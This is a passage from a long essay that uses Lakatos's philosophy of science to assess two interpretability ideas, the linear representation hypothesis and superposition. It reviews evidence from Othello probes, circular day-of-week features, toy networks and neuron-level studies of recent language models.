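A claim can also survive because its meaning changes. Lakatos had studied this in mathematics, using the formula corners − edges + faces = 2 for solids with flat faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A defender can reply that a picture frame is not a proper polyhedron. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who excludes counterexamples this way too freely is left with the trivial claim that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds.

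The term "feature" can be treated the same way. The glossary of the 2020 essay defines a feature as a function that assigns a single number to each input, and adds that a *meaningful* feature responds to a property people can put into words. Shai observed that people who call features the fundamental units of networks often mean representations, or the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Sharkey proposes defining features as the properties of an input that activate particular mechanisms. Each definition may be sensible, but a result may refute a claim about features under one definition and not under another. A fair reconstruction has to judge each prediction by the meaning researchers used when they made it, even if they later changed that meaning.

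The remaining mistake is to count a better tool as a confirmed prediction. A bigger telescope shows more stars whether or not Newton was right. Galle's sighting of Neptune supported Newton's theory because Le Verrier had used the theory to predict where the planet would be. A sparse autoencoder that yields many latents with clear meanings is a better instrument than a list of neurons with mixed meanings, but this alone does little to confirm that networks store features as directions. The method can only express an activation as a sum of directions, so it would return directions even if the network stored information in some other way. To test the claim, researchers need a result that the method could have failed to produce, such as a specific change in the network's output when they alter one latent and no others.

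## Testing the first candidate: the linear representation hypothesis

The idea that networks store features as directions is older than mechanistic interpretability, but it became popular only recently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 612 papers that use the phrase up to December 2025, 447 of them from 2025. The phrase covers several claims, some of which have already failed.

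### Versions of the hypothesis

The usual statement comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In a linear representation, each feature has its own direction. The network represents several features at once by adding up their directions, each multiplied by the strength of the feature:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

Here h is the activation vector, Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is its strength. The earlier example of a sentence that was both French and formal, a = 5f + 2g, has two features. Only the way the network represents features has to be linear. It may need many nonlinear layers to detect that a text is French, as long as it then represents the result by adding some amount of f to the activation vector.

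The formula doesn't specify how many features behave this way. Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Elhage and colleagues had made an intermediate claim, that linearity is "widespread".

A single counterexample refutes the strong version of the hypothesis. The weak version claims only that some features are represented linearly, so, as Lee and colleagues point out, its defenders can always say that a nonlinear feature was not one of those, and nothing can refute it. The version in between could be refuted in principle, but only by counting a network's features, and researchers do not agree on what to count.

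The formula also makes two separate claims about each feature. *One-dimensionality* means that a single direction, and so a single number, captures the feature. *Additivity* means that the network combines features by adding their vectors, and that a longer vector represents more of the same feature. Elhage and colleagues treated the two as one claim, which caused confusion two years later.

Lee and colleagues would replace all the general versions with local ones. Under their proposal, a researcher names the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data, and sets a tolerance for error. The feature is linearly represented there if some linear function of the activation vector predicts it within that tolerance. The researcher tests separately whether the network *uses* the representation, by changing the activation vector and checking whether the output changes to match. Claims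 of this kind are easy to test, but each is too narrow to be a hard core, because researchers would not give up interpretability if one model's twelfth layer turned out not to represent sentiment linearly.

### From reading a concept to steering with it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noticed that researchers used "linear" in three ways. Some meant that pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" all differ in the same direction. Others meant that a concept can be read from the activations with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum fitted to predict some property. Still others meant that adding a vector to the activations changes the concept in the output, which is called *steering*. Park and colleagues proved that the three meanings are connected.

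At its last layer, a language model has an activation vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for every word that could come next. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). In a comparison of two words the constant of proportionality cancels, which leaves

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ_queen − γ_king).

Suppose that "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and all similar differences point in the same direction, g. Then the right-hand side is a positive multiple of λ · g for each pair. A researcher can therefore use λ · g to measure how strongly the model favours the female word.

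To steer, the researcher adds c times a vector s to λ. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" change by c times s · (γ_queen − γ_king), so "queen" becomes more likely relative to "king" if s · g is positive. The odds between "king" and the French "roi" stay the same if s is perpendicular to the direction that separates English from French. Park and colleagues show that the right s is the direction that separates contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" from "She is the monarch of England".

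The vectors g and s need not be the same, and the angle between them has no fixed meaning. Doubling the first entry of every context vector and halving the first entry of every word vector leaves all the dot products unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before. But if g and s were both (1, 1), g becomes (0.5, 1) and s becomes (2, 1), which are about 37 degrees apart. Park and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring that concepts which can vary independently, such as gender and language, be perpendicular. With that choice, g and s become the same vector, and one can calculate s from g and the covariances of the word vectors.

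Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give an example of a problem that arises when researchers ignore such choices. Andy Arditi and colleagues had found a vector that controls whether a model refuses a request. In one experiment they added the vector to the activations, so its length mattered. In another they removed the activations' component along the vector, so only its direction mattered. Both experiments worked, and Arditi and colleagues reported both as evidence for one refusal direction, but Yao and colleagues argue that they support two different claims.

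Park and colleagues tested their account on LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, with 27 concepts. For each concept they averaged the differences between word pairs, leaving out one pair at a time, and checked whether the omitted pair's difference pointed the same way as the average. It aligned much more closely than random word pairs did for 26 concepts, all except the relation between a thing and its part. The direction from French to Spanish, calculated from word pairs alone, also separated random passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the direction from male to female did not. When they added the male-to-female vector to the context "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and when they added the largest amount, "king" fell out of the top five.

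The last two results count as novel by Zahar's rule, because Park and colleagues had used neither Wikipedia passages nor steering to find the directions. Their finding that most unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular is weaker evidence, because almost any two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes the similar objection that the reported geometry appears almost everywhere, even where it should not.

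The theorems also cover only the last layer, where the formula for word probabilities already contains a dot product. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) explain that linear structure should arise there because the formula and the usual training objective both favour it. Experimenters keep finding the clearest directions in the middle of the network, though this explanation would lead one to expect them at the end. In one comparison of six traits, including hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. It counts against the explanation of why directions form, but not against the claim that they exist.

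### Evidence from analogies, Othello and steering

The "queen" example goes back to 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that the vectors a network learns for words satisfy king − man + woman ≈ queen. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, later scored 75% on analogy questions of this form, but below 30% on a larger set of questions published in 2016. Park and colleagues took 22 of their concepts from that larger set and got a much better result, partly because their test was less demanding. It required only that the difference between paired words point roughly the right way, not that the arithmetic produce the right word.

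Othello provided a much sharper test. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of *Toy Models*, and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the game, given only the list of earlier moves. A small nonlinear network could read the position from the transformer's activations, square by square. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different position, the transformer chose moves that were legal in the new position. So it had a representation of the board and used it. But linear probes could not recover which squares held black pieces and which held white. Lee and colleagues put the probes' accuracy at 62 to 75%. This looked like good evidence against the hypothesis.

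Chris Olah replied that the transformer might still represent the board linearly, but with different features. Neel Nanda reached the same conclusion independently, and describes his test of it in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. The transformer plays both sides, so Nanda trained probes to classify pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer. Adding and subtracting along the new directions also changed the represented position, and the transformer again played legal moves.

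The earlier failure can be explained by how a piece's colour relates to whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A piece is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so a probe trained to classify pieces by colour fails on a network that stores m and t as two directions.

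Nanda calls Olah's reply an informal pre-registered prediction, made against the evidence of the time. It is novel even in Lakatos's original, demanding sense, and is the hypothesis's closest equivalent to Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune. Le Verrier was more specific, though. Olah predicted only that some suitable set of features existed, so if Nanda had found nothing, a defender could have said that the right features had not yet been found. The episode is convincing because the new features could also be used to edit the model's moves, a test that nobody had used to find them.

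Since then researchers have found directions in language models for the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books, the sentiment of film reviews, and liberal or conservative perspective. In 2024 an Anthropic team strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which reviews the case on both sides, accepts that a direction often approximates a feature people can name and that, over a useful range, moving further along the direction often gives more of the feature.

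A long list of successes is weak evidence about features nobody has tested. In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues took a more useful approach and looked for the conditions under which linearity appears. They tested whether a linear function could turn a model's vector for a subject into its vector for a related object, such as a country into its capital. It could when the two often occurred together in the training data. They found no such function for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives, although earlier work had shown that a model can recall these facts accurately. In their experiments, linearity therefore depends on how often a fact appears in the training data, which neither the strong nor the weak version of the hypothesis predicts.

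### Days of the week in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one number. They excluded those that only combine simpler features, whether these can vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or are active only one at a time, like dog breeds. They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation of its axes splits it in either of these ways. Points on a unit circle form an irreducible feature because each coordinate limits the other. If the first is 1, for example, the second must be 0.

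They searched for circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, an open model, by grouping similar latents from sparse autoencoders. Because a sparse autoencoder is trained to use few latents at a time, they expected it to cover a circle with many similar latents, which would appear as a cluster. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on their measure of irreducibility.

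A circle is a natural way to represent the days of the week, since they repeat in a cycle. Engels and colleagues tested whether models use such circles to calculate by giving them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems with days and 125 of 144 with months, and Llama 3 8B did about as well. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the day problems and 10 of the month problems, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

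They then moved the activation vector for a prompt about Monday to, for example, Friday's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. If the model calculates with the circle, it should now answer "Sunday" instead of "Wednesday". In early layers, the edit had nearly the same effect as copying in all of the layer's activations from a prompt about Friday. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer became on average about thirteen times as likely as the old one. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer followed the point's angle.

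A further comparison suggests that the plane is real and not a product of fitting. Engels and colleagues had located it at layer 8 in two ways, by fitting a probe to the sums and by clustering latents without using the sums. The fitted probe worked slightly better at layer 8 but had no effect when they applied it to layer 6, whereas the plane from the clusters worked almost equally well at both layers.

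These results count against one-dimensionality, since no single direction represents the day of the week, but they are compatible with additivity. The circle lies in a plane, and the network can add a vector in that plane to its other features just as it adds a vector along a single direction. Engels and colleagues agree, and in the published version they explain that they call the circles "non-linear" only because the subspace has more than one dimension.

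Even the case against one-dimensionality has a gap, because anyone can describe a point on a circle by two numbers, one for each axis, and call these two one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues answer that such features would mean nothing separately. That is fair, but it moves the argument from geometry to what counts as a feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) raises the possibility that the circle is a by-product of storage. If a network has a separate direction for each month and has to compress them into fewer dimensions, months that behave alike in the data end up close together, which can produce an ordered circle. This could explain why GPT-2 has circles it can't calculate with. It does less to explain Mistral, where editing the circle changed the answers.

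### Sequences stored by size

A better counterexample to additivity comes from an older type of network. It is easiest to understand through a trick that Elhage and colleagues described in an appendix in 2022, as an example of what they thought large networks were unlikely to do. Take two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and store both in a single number:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z,

where Z is a whole number and ⌊Zx⌋ means Zx rounded down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t is (3 + 0.52)/10 = 0.352. The first decimal place gives x roughly, as 0.3, and the remaining digits give y. Both numbers lie along the same direction and differ only in scale, so no linear probe can separate them. Doubling t does not give twice as much of either.

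Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found something similar in trained networks. They trained gated recurrent units to memorise a short sequence and repeat it. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running memory vector. The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace, but the smallest networks, with 48 or 64 numbers in memory, instead stored tokens from different positions at different magnitudes. The positions sit one inside another like the layers of an onion, and any direction cuts through several layers.

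These networks refute the strong version, because changing a vector's magnitude changes which token it stands for. It is less clear how far this result generalizes. The networks were tiny and were not transformers, and the larger ones, with vectors of 128 to 1,024 numbers, did store tokens in separate linear subspaces. This fits the argument of Elhage and colleagues that nonlinear storage is possible but inefficient, so a network would use it mainly when short of room. But Csordás and colleagues found that the larger networks were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. They also point out that researchers running causal tests inside a network usually intervene only on linear representations. Such tests would seldom detect onion-like mechanisms, even if these were common.

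### Curved representations in large models

In large transformers, most of the recent counterexamples are curves. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three language models arrange numbers along a spiral when they add two-digit numbers. Another team found that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 arranges the elements of the periodic table along a spiral. Researchers call smooth curves and surfaces *manifolds*.

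A spiral, like a circle, can fit inside a linear subspace, so it is compatible with additivity. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) presents a harder case, which concerns how language models represent an estimated distribution with mean μ and spread σ. If μ and σ were two features that add, the surface of all their combinations would be the sum of one curve for μ and one for σ. A surface interpolated on that assumption did not match the true shape, possibly because the two parameters interact. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that μ and σ together form one two-dimensional feature, in which case they would not have to add. The same reply would work for any two features that failed to add, so it needs independent support.

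The study also points out that a flat boundary can separate three groups of points on a curved surface, so a linear probe may succeed perfectly on a curved representation. Many of the successes in the literature come from probes, and they are weaker evidence about the shape of representations than the number of papers suggests.

### Olah's redefinition

Olah responded to the circles in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024). He acknowledged that the definition in *Toy Models* had mixed up two claims, and he kept only one of them. Under the new definition, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity, and a feature may have any number of dimensions. Olah thought that if features were multidimensional, most work in the field could continue with little change. But if features did not add and scale, he thought it would be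 "back to the drawing board", and even basic questions, such as how to think about weights, would reopen.

In the same note, Olah recommends Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* for its account of how definitions improve during research. The defenders of the formula for solids in that book narrow a definition to exclude the picture frame, whereas Olah widened a definition so that it covered the circles. Either change can be harmless or evasive, depending on whether the new claim still rules something out.

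The redefinition is not ad hoc₁, because it rules something out. If scaling changes only intensity, all points of a curved feature on the same ray from zero have the same meaning, so a change of meaning requires a change of angle. The days of the week should therefore form a cone, with the angle giving the day and the distance from the tip giving the intensity, and onion representations should not occur.

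It doesn't look ad hoc₃ either. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues referred readers to an appendix on multidimensional features, which Olah concedes in his note they never published. They had at least anticipated the problem and planned to solve it by extending the definition, but without the appendix nobody can check whether they planned the same extension Olah made.

The new definition has little confirmation so far. Engels and colleagues report that the days of the week are best thought of as a cone and that Mistral's answers follow the angle, as the new definition requires. But these are the circles that led Olah to revise the definition, so under Zahar's rule they count little in its favour. Olah also suggested testing whether a feature is truly continuous by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. The published paper by Engels and colleagues, which cites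 Olah's note, includes a similar test. Mistral places "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. This result was new and could have come out otherwise, but it doesn't favour the new definition over the old one. If Sunday and Monday each had a separate direction and both were slightly active, their sum would also fall between them.

The most obvious independent check goes against the new definition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes "value-coding" features, in which the position along a direction represents a value, such as a coordinate, rather than an amount. Latitude seems to be one of these. Doubling a vector's length along a latitude direction would mean a different place, not more latitude, so one of the standard examples of a linear feature may break the scaling rule. If so, the redefinition dropped a claim that circular features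 had refuted but kept the scaling rule, which doesn't fit some of the hypothesis's own evidence.

The wider definition lets features have several dimensions, so researchers now also have to decide where one feature ends and the next begins. Sharkey lists this problem among the anomalies that sparse autoencoders leave unsolved. Engels and colleagues have a statistical criterion, but they had to relax it into a matter of degree before applying it to real models. They also could not explain why their search found so few interpretable multidimensional features.

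### Applying the membership tests

Othello is the clearest case for the blame test. When linear probes failed, Olah and Nanda blamed the choice of features. In response to the circles, Olah gave up the claim that features are one-dimensional but kept the claim that they add. Elhage and colleagues had prepared a defence in advance when they remarked that one can treat apparently nonlinear representations as linear ones "with more exotic features". A commenter on Smith's post calls a vaguer definition of "feature" a "common move" for rescuing the hypothesis. Researchers have therefore protected additivity, sometimes with good results and sometimes in a way that could protect it against any evidence.

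Interpretability researchers have not protected the strong version of the hypothesis from refutation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, says that the strong version is false for some models and that the one-dimensional definition has been "refuted". Neither point led these researchers to doubt that interpretability was worth pursuing.

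The removal test counts more strongly against additivity than Olah's remark about the drawing board suggests. In 2022 Lee Sharkey co-wrote a proposal to interpret networks through polytopes, the flat-sided regions into which a network divides its inputs, and to expect linear representations only in some of those regions. In 2023 Sharkey co-wrote one of the first papers to apply sparse autoencoders, which assume additivity, to language models. Csordás and colleagues gave up linearity for their small networks, then looked for the mechanism those networks use to read the onion representation. These researchers still aimed to explain a network by its internal parts, but they changed their view of what form those parts take to suit the case.

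The hypothesis does best on the guidance test. Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all follow from the formula for h, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) calls the hypothesis the most prominent proposal for unifying the field's methods. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) adds that explanations of how models write poems or answer simple questions are based on linear features. Researchers can also use the formula to decide how to respond when a probe fails, as Nanda did by looking for different features. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, nearly forty papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, while six report counterexamples and two test it statistically. Researchers are treating the hypothesis as a working principle, but those who try only linear methods can't discover that a nonlinear one would have worked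 better.

The hypothesis's claims therefore play different roles in the programme. One-dimensionality belonged to the protective belt, and researchers replaced it in 2024 when circular features made it awkward to keep. The strong version was never in the core, because researchers dropped it as soon as there was a clear counterexample. The weak version is too safe to need protection. Additivity is harder to classify. For Olah, and perhaps for others at Anthropic, it is close to being part of the core, since giving it up would mean starting again. Across the field, it fits the positive heuristic better, like Newton's spinning-top principle.

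This verdict favours Shai in the dispute with Sharkey, because giving up the claim that features are directions is not enough to make parameter decomposition a rival programme.

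## Testing the second candidate: superposition

A residual stream with 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so a language model that kept its features strictly perpendicular could store no more than 768 of them there. That seems far too few for everything such a model can write about. Superposition, the use of directions that overlap slightly, would let the model store more features, but with some errors. It would also explain polysemantic neurons. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, most features can't have their own neuron, and each neuron has to help represent several.

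Related ideas already existed in neuroscience and in compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering a signal from few measurements. But Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration that superposition occurs in a neural network. In 2022 they built a network small enough to show clearly whether it does.

### A network with too few dimensions

The network takes in a list x of n numbers, squeezes it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and tries to recover the original:

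h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each number in x is the strength of one feature, and each column of W is the direction the network gives that feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every feature's direction. The network then adds a constant from b to each result, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. In the training data, each feature is absent with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features that the researchers declared important. The researchers had made up the features, so they knew exactly what the network had to store, which nobody knows about a language model.

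Without the ReLU, superposition never helps the network. A network with 20 features and 5 dimensions keeps the 5 most important features and drops the other 15, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the network does the same as long as most features are present most of the time. As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the network began to store more than 5.

An example with two features and one dimension shows why. The network can ignore the second feature, with W = (1, 0), or store the two in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). With opposite directions and zero bias, if only the first feature is active, with strength 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the two readings are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the second into 0, so both outputs are correct. If both features are active with strength 0.8, they cancel and both outputs are 0. Errors occur only when both features are active.

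A short calculation shows when the risk is worth taking. Let p be the probability that a feature is active, and let both features be equally important. A network that ignores the second feature and always outputs its average value has an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. A network that stores the features in opposite directions gets each output wrong by the smaller of the two strengths, so its expected loss is p²/3. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7. Below that, storing both features is better, and at p = 0.1 the loss is about nine times smaller. The better set of weights changes abruptly from (1, 0) to (1, −1) as p falls past 4/7. Elhage and colleagues call such a jump a phase change, and found it both in trained networks and in their own more general calculation.

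### Five features in a pentagon

When the team gave a network two dimensions and five equally important, sparse features, the network arranged the features' directions as a regular pentagon. We can represent these directions as five arrows of length one, 72 degrees apart and numbered in order round the circle. The dot product of two neighbours is cos 72° = 0.309, and that of two non-neighbours is cos 144° = −0.809. In this example, every bias is −0.309.

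Suppose that only feature 1 is active, at full strength. The outputs are:

- feature 1: 1 − 0.309 = 0.691
- its neighbours, features 2 and 5: 0.309 − 0.309 = 0
- features 3 and 4: −0.809 − 0.309 = −1.118, which the ReLU turns into 0

The bias is just large enough to reduce the neighbours' readings to zero, but it also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.691. Trained networks compensate by lengthening the arrows. With arrows about 1.2 times as long and a bias of −0.447, the reading for a feature that is active alone is exactly 1.

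When features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, are both active in the original network, the output for each is 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which becomes 0. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent from the input, has an output of 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309 and is the only feature to appear in the output. Two active neighbours are both recovered correctly, since the output for each is 1 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 1. But five of the ten possible pairs are non-neighbours, so half of all pairs fail.

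The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. Two or more of the five are active together on about 2% of inputs if each is active 5% of the time, but on 81% if each is active half the time. In the second case, the network would do better to represent two features accurately and leave out the rest.

The pentagon also produces polysemantic neurons. Suppose the two numbers in h are the activations of two neurons, and the arrow for feature 1 points along the first neuron's axis. The first neuron then responds to the five features with activations of 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. It responds to all five, although the network represents each feature by its own direction.

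Larger toy networks formed other regular shapes. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and Ŵᵢ is that direction scaled to length one. For a pentagon the sum is 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension. The features in the trained networks clustered at 2/5 and at a few other fractions, including 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle and 1/2 for an opposite pair. Nobody had put these shapes into the model, but the team thought them almost "too elegant to be true" and suspected that they were partly peculiar to the toy model. The features in that experiment were independent and equally common, unlike the features of real text.

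### Predictions for real networks

Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks are noisy imitations of much larger ones in which each feature has its own neuron. If so, a suitable method should extract more features from a layer than the layer has neurons. Common and important features should tend to get their own neurons, while rare ones share. Features that share a neuron should be largely unrelated in meaning, because the network groups features that interfere little with each other.

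Much of what researchers took as confirmation was weak by Lakatos's standards. Polysemantic neurons were the anomaly the hypothesis had to explain, so by Zahar's rule they don't count as support for it. Two results from 2023 suggested that the anomaly was severe in language models. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small model on a 14-point scale of interpretability, and the median score was 0. An automated study at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both results describe how hard neurons were to interpret with the tools of the time, and neither isolates superposition as the cause. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers adopted in response to superposition, produced more readable latents than there were neurons, but their design assumes that the extra features exist.

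The circuit in the 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues was better evidence, because it came from the weights of a real network. In the layer after InceptionV1's car detector, the car feature seemed to spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers concluded that the network stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons and that a later layer could read it back, as the toy network does with Wᵀ. That would be superposition in a network nobody had designed to show it. In 2026, one of the two people who had found the circuit withdrew this interpretation.

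### The car-and-dog circuit re-examined

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence, because no later neuron reads the car back out of the dog neurons. He argued that the car's apparent storage there is a by-product of ordinary generalisation, in which neurons build on whatever useful parts the previous layer offers. The 2020 essay showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata says he never saw another and knows of none published since.

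This is a strong objection because superposition requires both storage and retrieval. The weights from a car neuron to dog neurons show that the car neuron affects them, but not that the network can recover the car feature afterwards. Without that recovery, the pentagon would lose information.

Cammarata also reinterprets the best-known polysemantic neuron, the one for cat faces and the fronts of cars. As *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, describes it, the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars have in common. (The 2020 essay listed cat legs among the neuron's preferences too, so the V has to account for them as well.)

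A third piece of evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture that made the late layers overflow, and weak tools that made the result look worse than it was. Newer designs, which engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, remove the faults. In a model retrained with these changes, at the same size and on the same data, Cammarata judges 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

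Cammarata then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small version, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while in a larger version separate neurons respond to particular kinds. In their 2022 theory, Elhage and colleagues had used a working definition of a feature as something to which a large enough network would dedicate a neuron. By that definition, the particular kinds of car are features, and a small network that imitates the large one should pack them in among unrelated things, but Cammarata found broader categories instead.

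The result does not quite refute the theory. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the pentagon's five features rare enough, the toy network stopped storing it. A defender could say that the small classifier likewise dropped the features for particular kinds of car and kept one for cars in general. But nobody can measure the sparsity and importance of every feature in an image classifier, so defenders can choose whichever values give the observed outcome. If they do, the theory no longer predicts anything about the classifier.

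Cammarata's own explanation has a similar weakness. It attributes most apparent polysemanticity to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". With enough intermediate steps, a determined observer could link almost any two things, and an explanation that fits every mixture would be ad hoc₁. Recursive generalization avoids this problem because it also makes a claim about timing, that each new meaning should appear next to one the neuron already has. Cammarata retrained the original, messy InceptionV1, followed its least legible neurons through training, and reports that they did acquire new meanings close to their existing ones. A firmer test would ask people to judge how closely the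 meanings in each set are related, without telling them which sets came from real neurons and which from random pairings.

### Neurons in current language models

The case for neurons in language models began before Cammarata's essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with the latents of sparse autoencoders as units for tracing circuits. If superposition had spread each feature across many neurons, a circuit made of neurons should need many more parts than one made of latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were just as sparse, and they built a method that traces circuits through neurons directly.

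Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation, its two *poles*, separately. The activation of the simple neuron in the first section can't be negative. A neuron in a model like Qwen, however, passes one weighted sum of its inputs through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so its activation can be strongly positive for one kind of text and strongly negative for another. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

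These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against relying on them. They depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 reflects better tools, newer models and a more lenient definition, and nobody has separated their effects.

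Cammarata's colleagues reported firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model divides the neurons of a layer into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for every token, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.

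This result matters because a network that stored many features the way the pentagon does would have weak activity in many neurons at once, since each active feature produces small unwanted readings on its neighbours. If the model needed that weak activity to identify its features, removing it should do serious damage, but removing it did little damage on average text.

Tigges and colleagues also switched from listing the texts that activate a neuron to tracing which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output. They grouped these patterns into *modes*, and found that most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. A second model, given only the description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is fairly easy because random text seldom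 resembles those passages. When the second model simulated the neuron's activations token by token, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. New texts written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This last result is the most impressive by Zahar's rule, because the new texts could not have helped anyone find the descriptions. The team still concedes that some neurons are truly polysemantic, such as one for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

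Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. Every neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. They interpreted these vectors with the J-lens, an Anthropic technique that translates a vector in the middle of a network into the words it tends to promote later. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if we consider only its inputs, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

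Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. We would expect more under superposition, because if a neuron helps to write two unrelated features, its fixed vector must contain part of each, so it adds both every time it fires. Other neurons then have to cancel the unwanted one. However, the lens used for the measurement reports words, so it can miss a concept that no word expresses.

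They also addressed two older objections to neurons. When they moved a neuron's output to a different layer, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were indeed spread over many neurons, so making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, but the neurons involved mostly represented related concepts. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) put neurons to practical use. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and steered models about as well as trained methods did.

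### The critics

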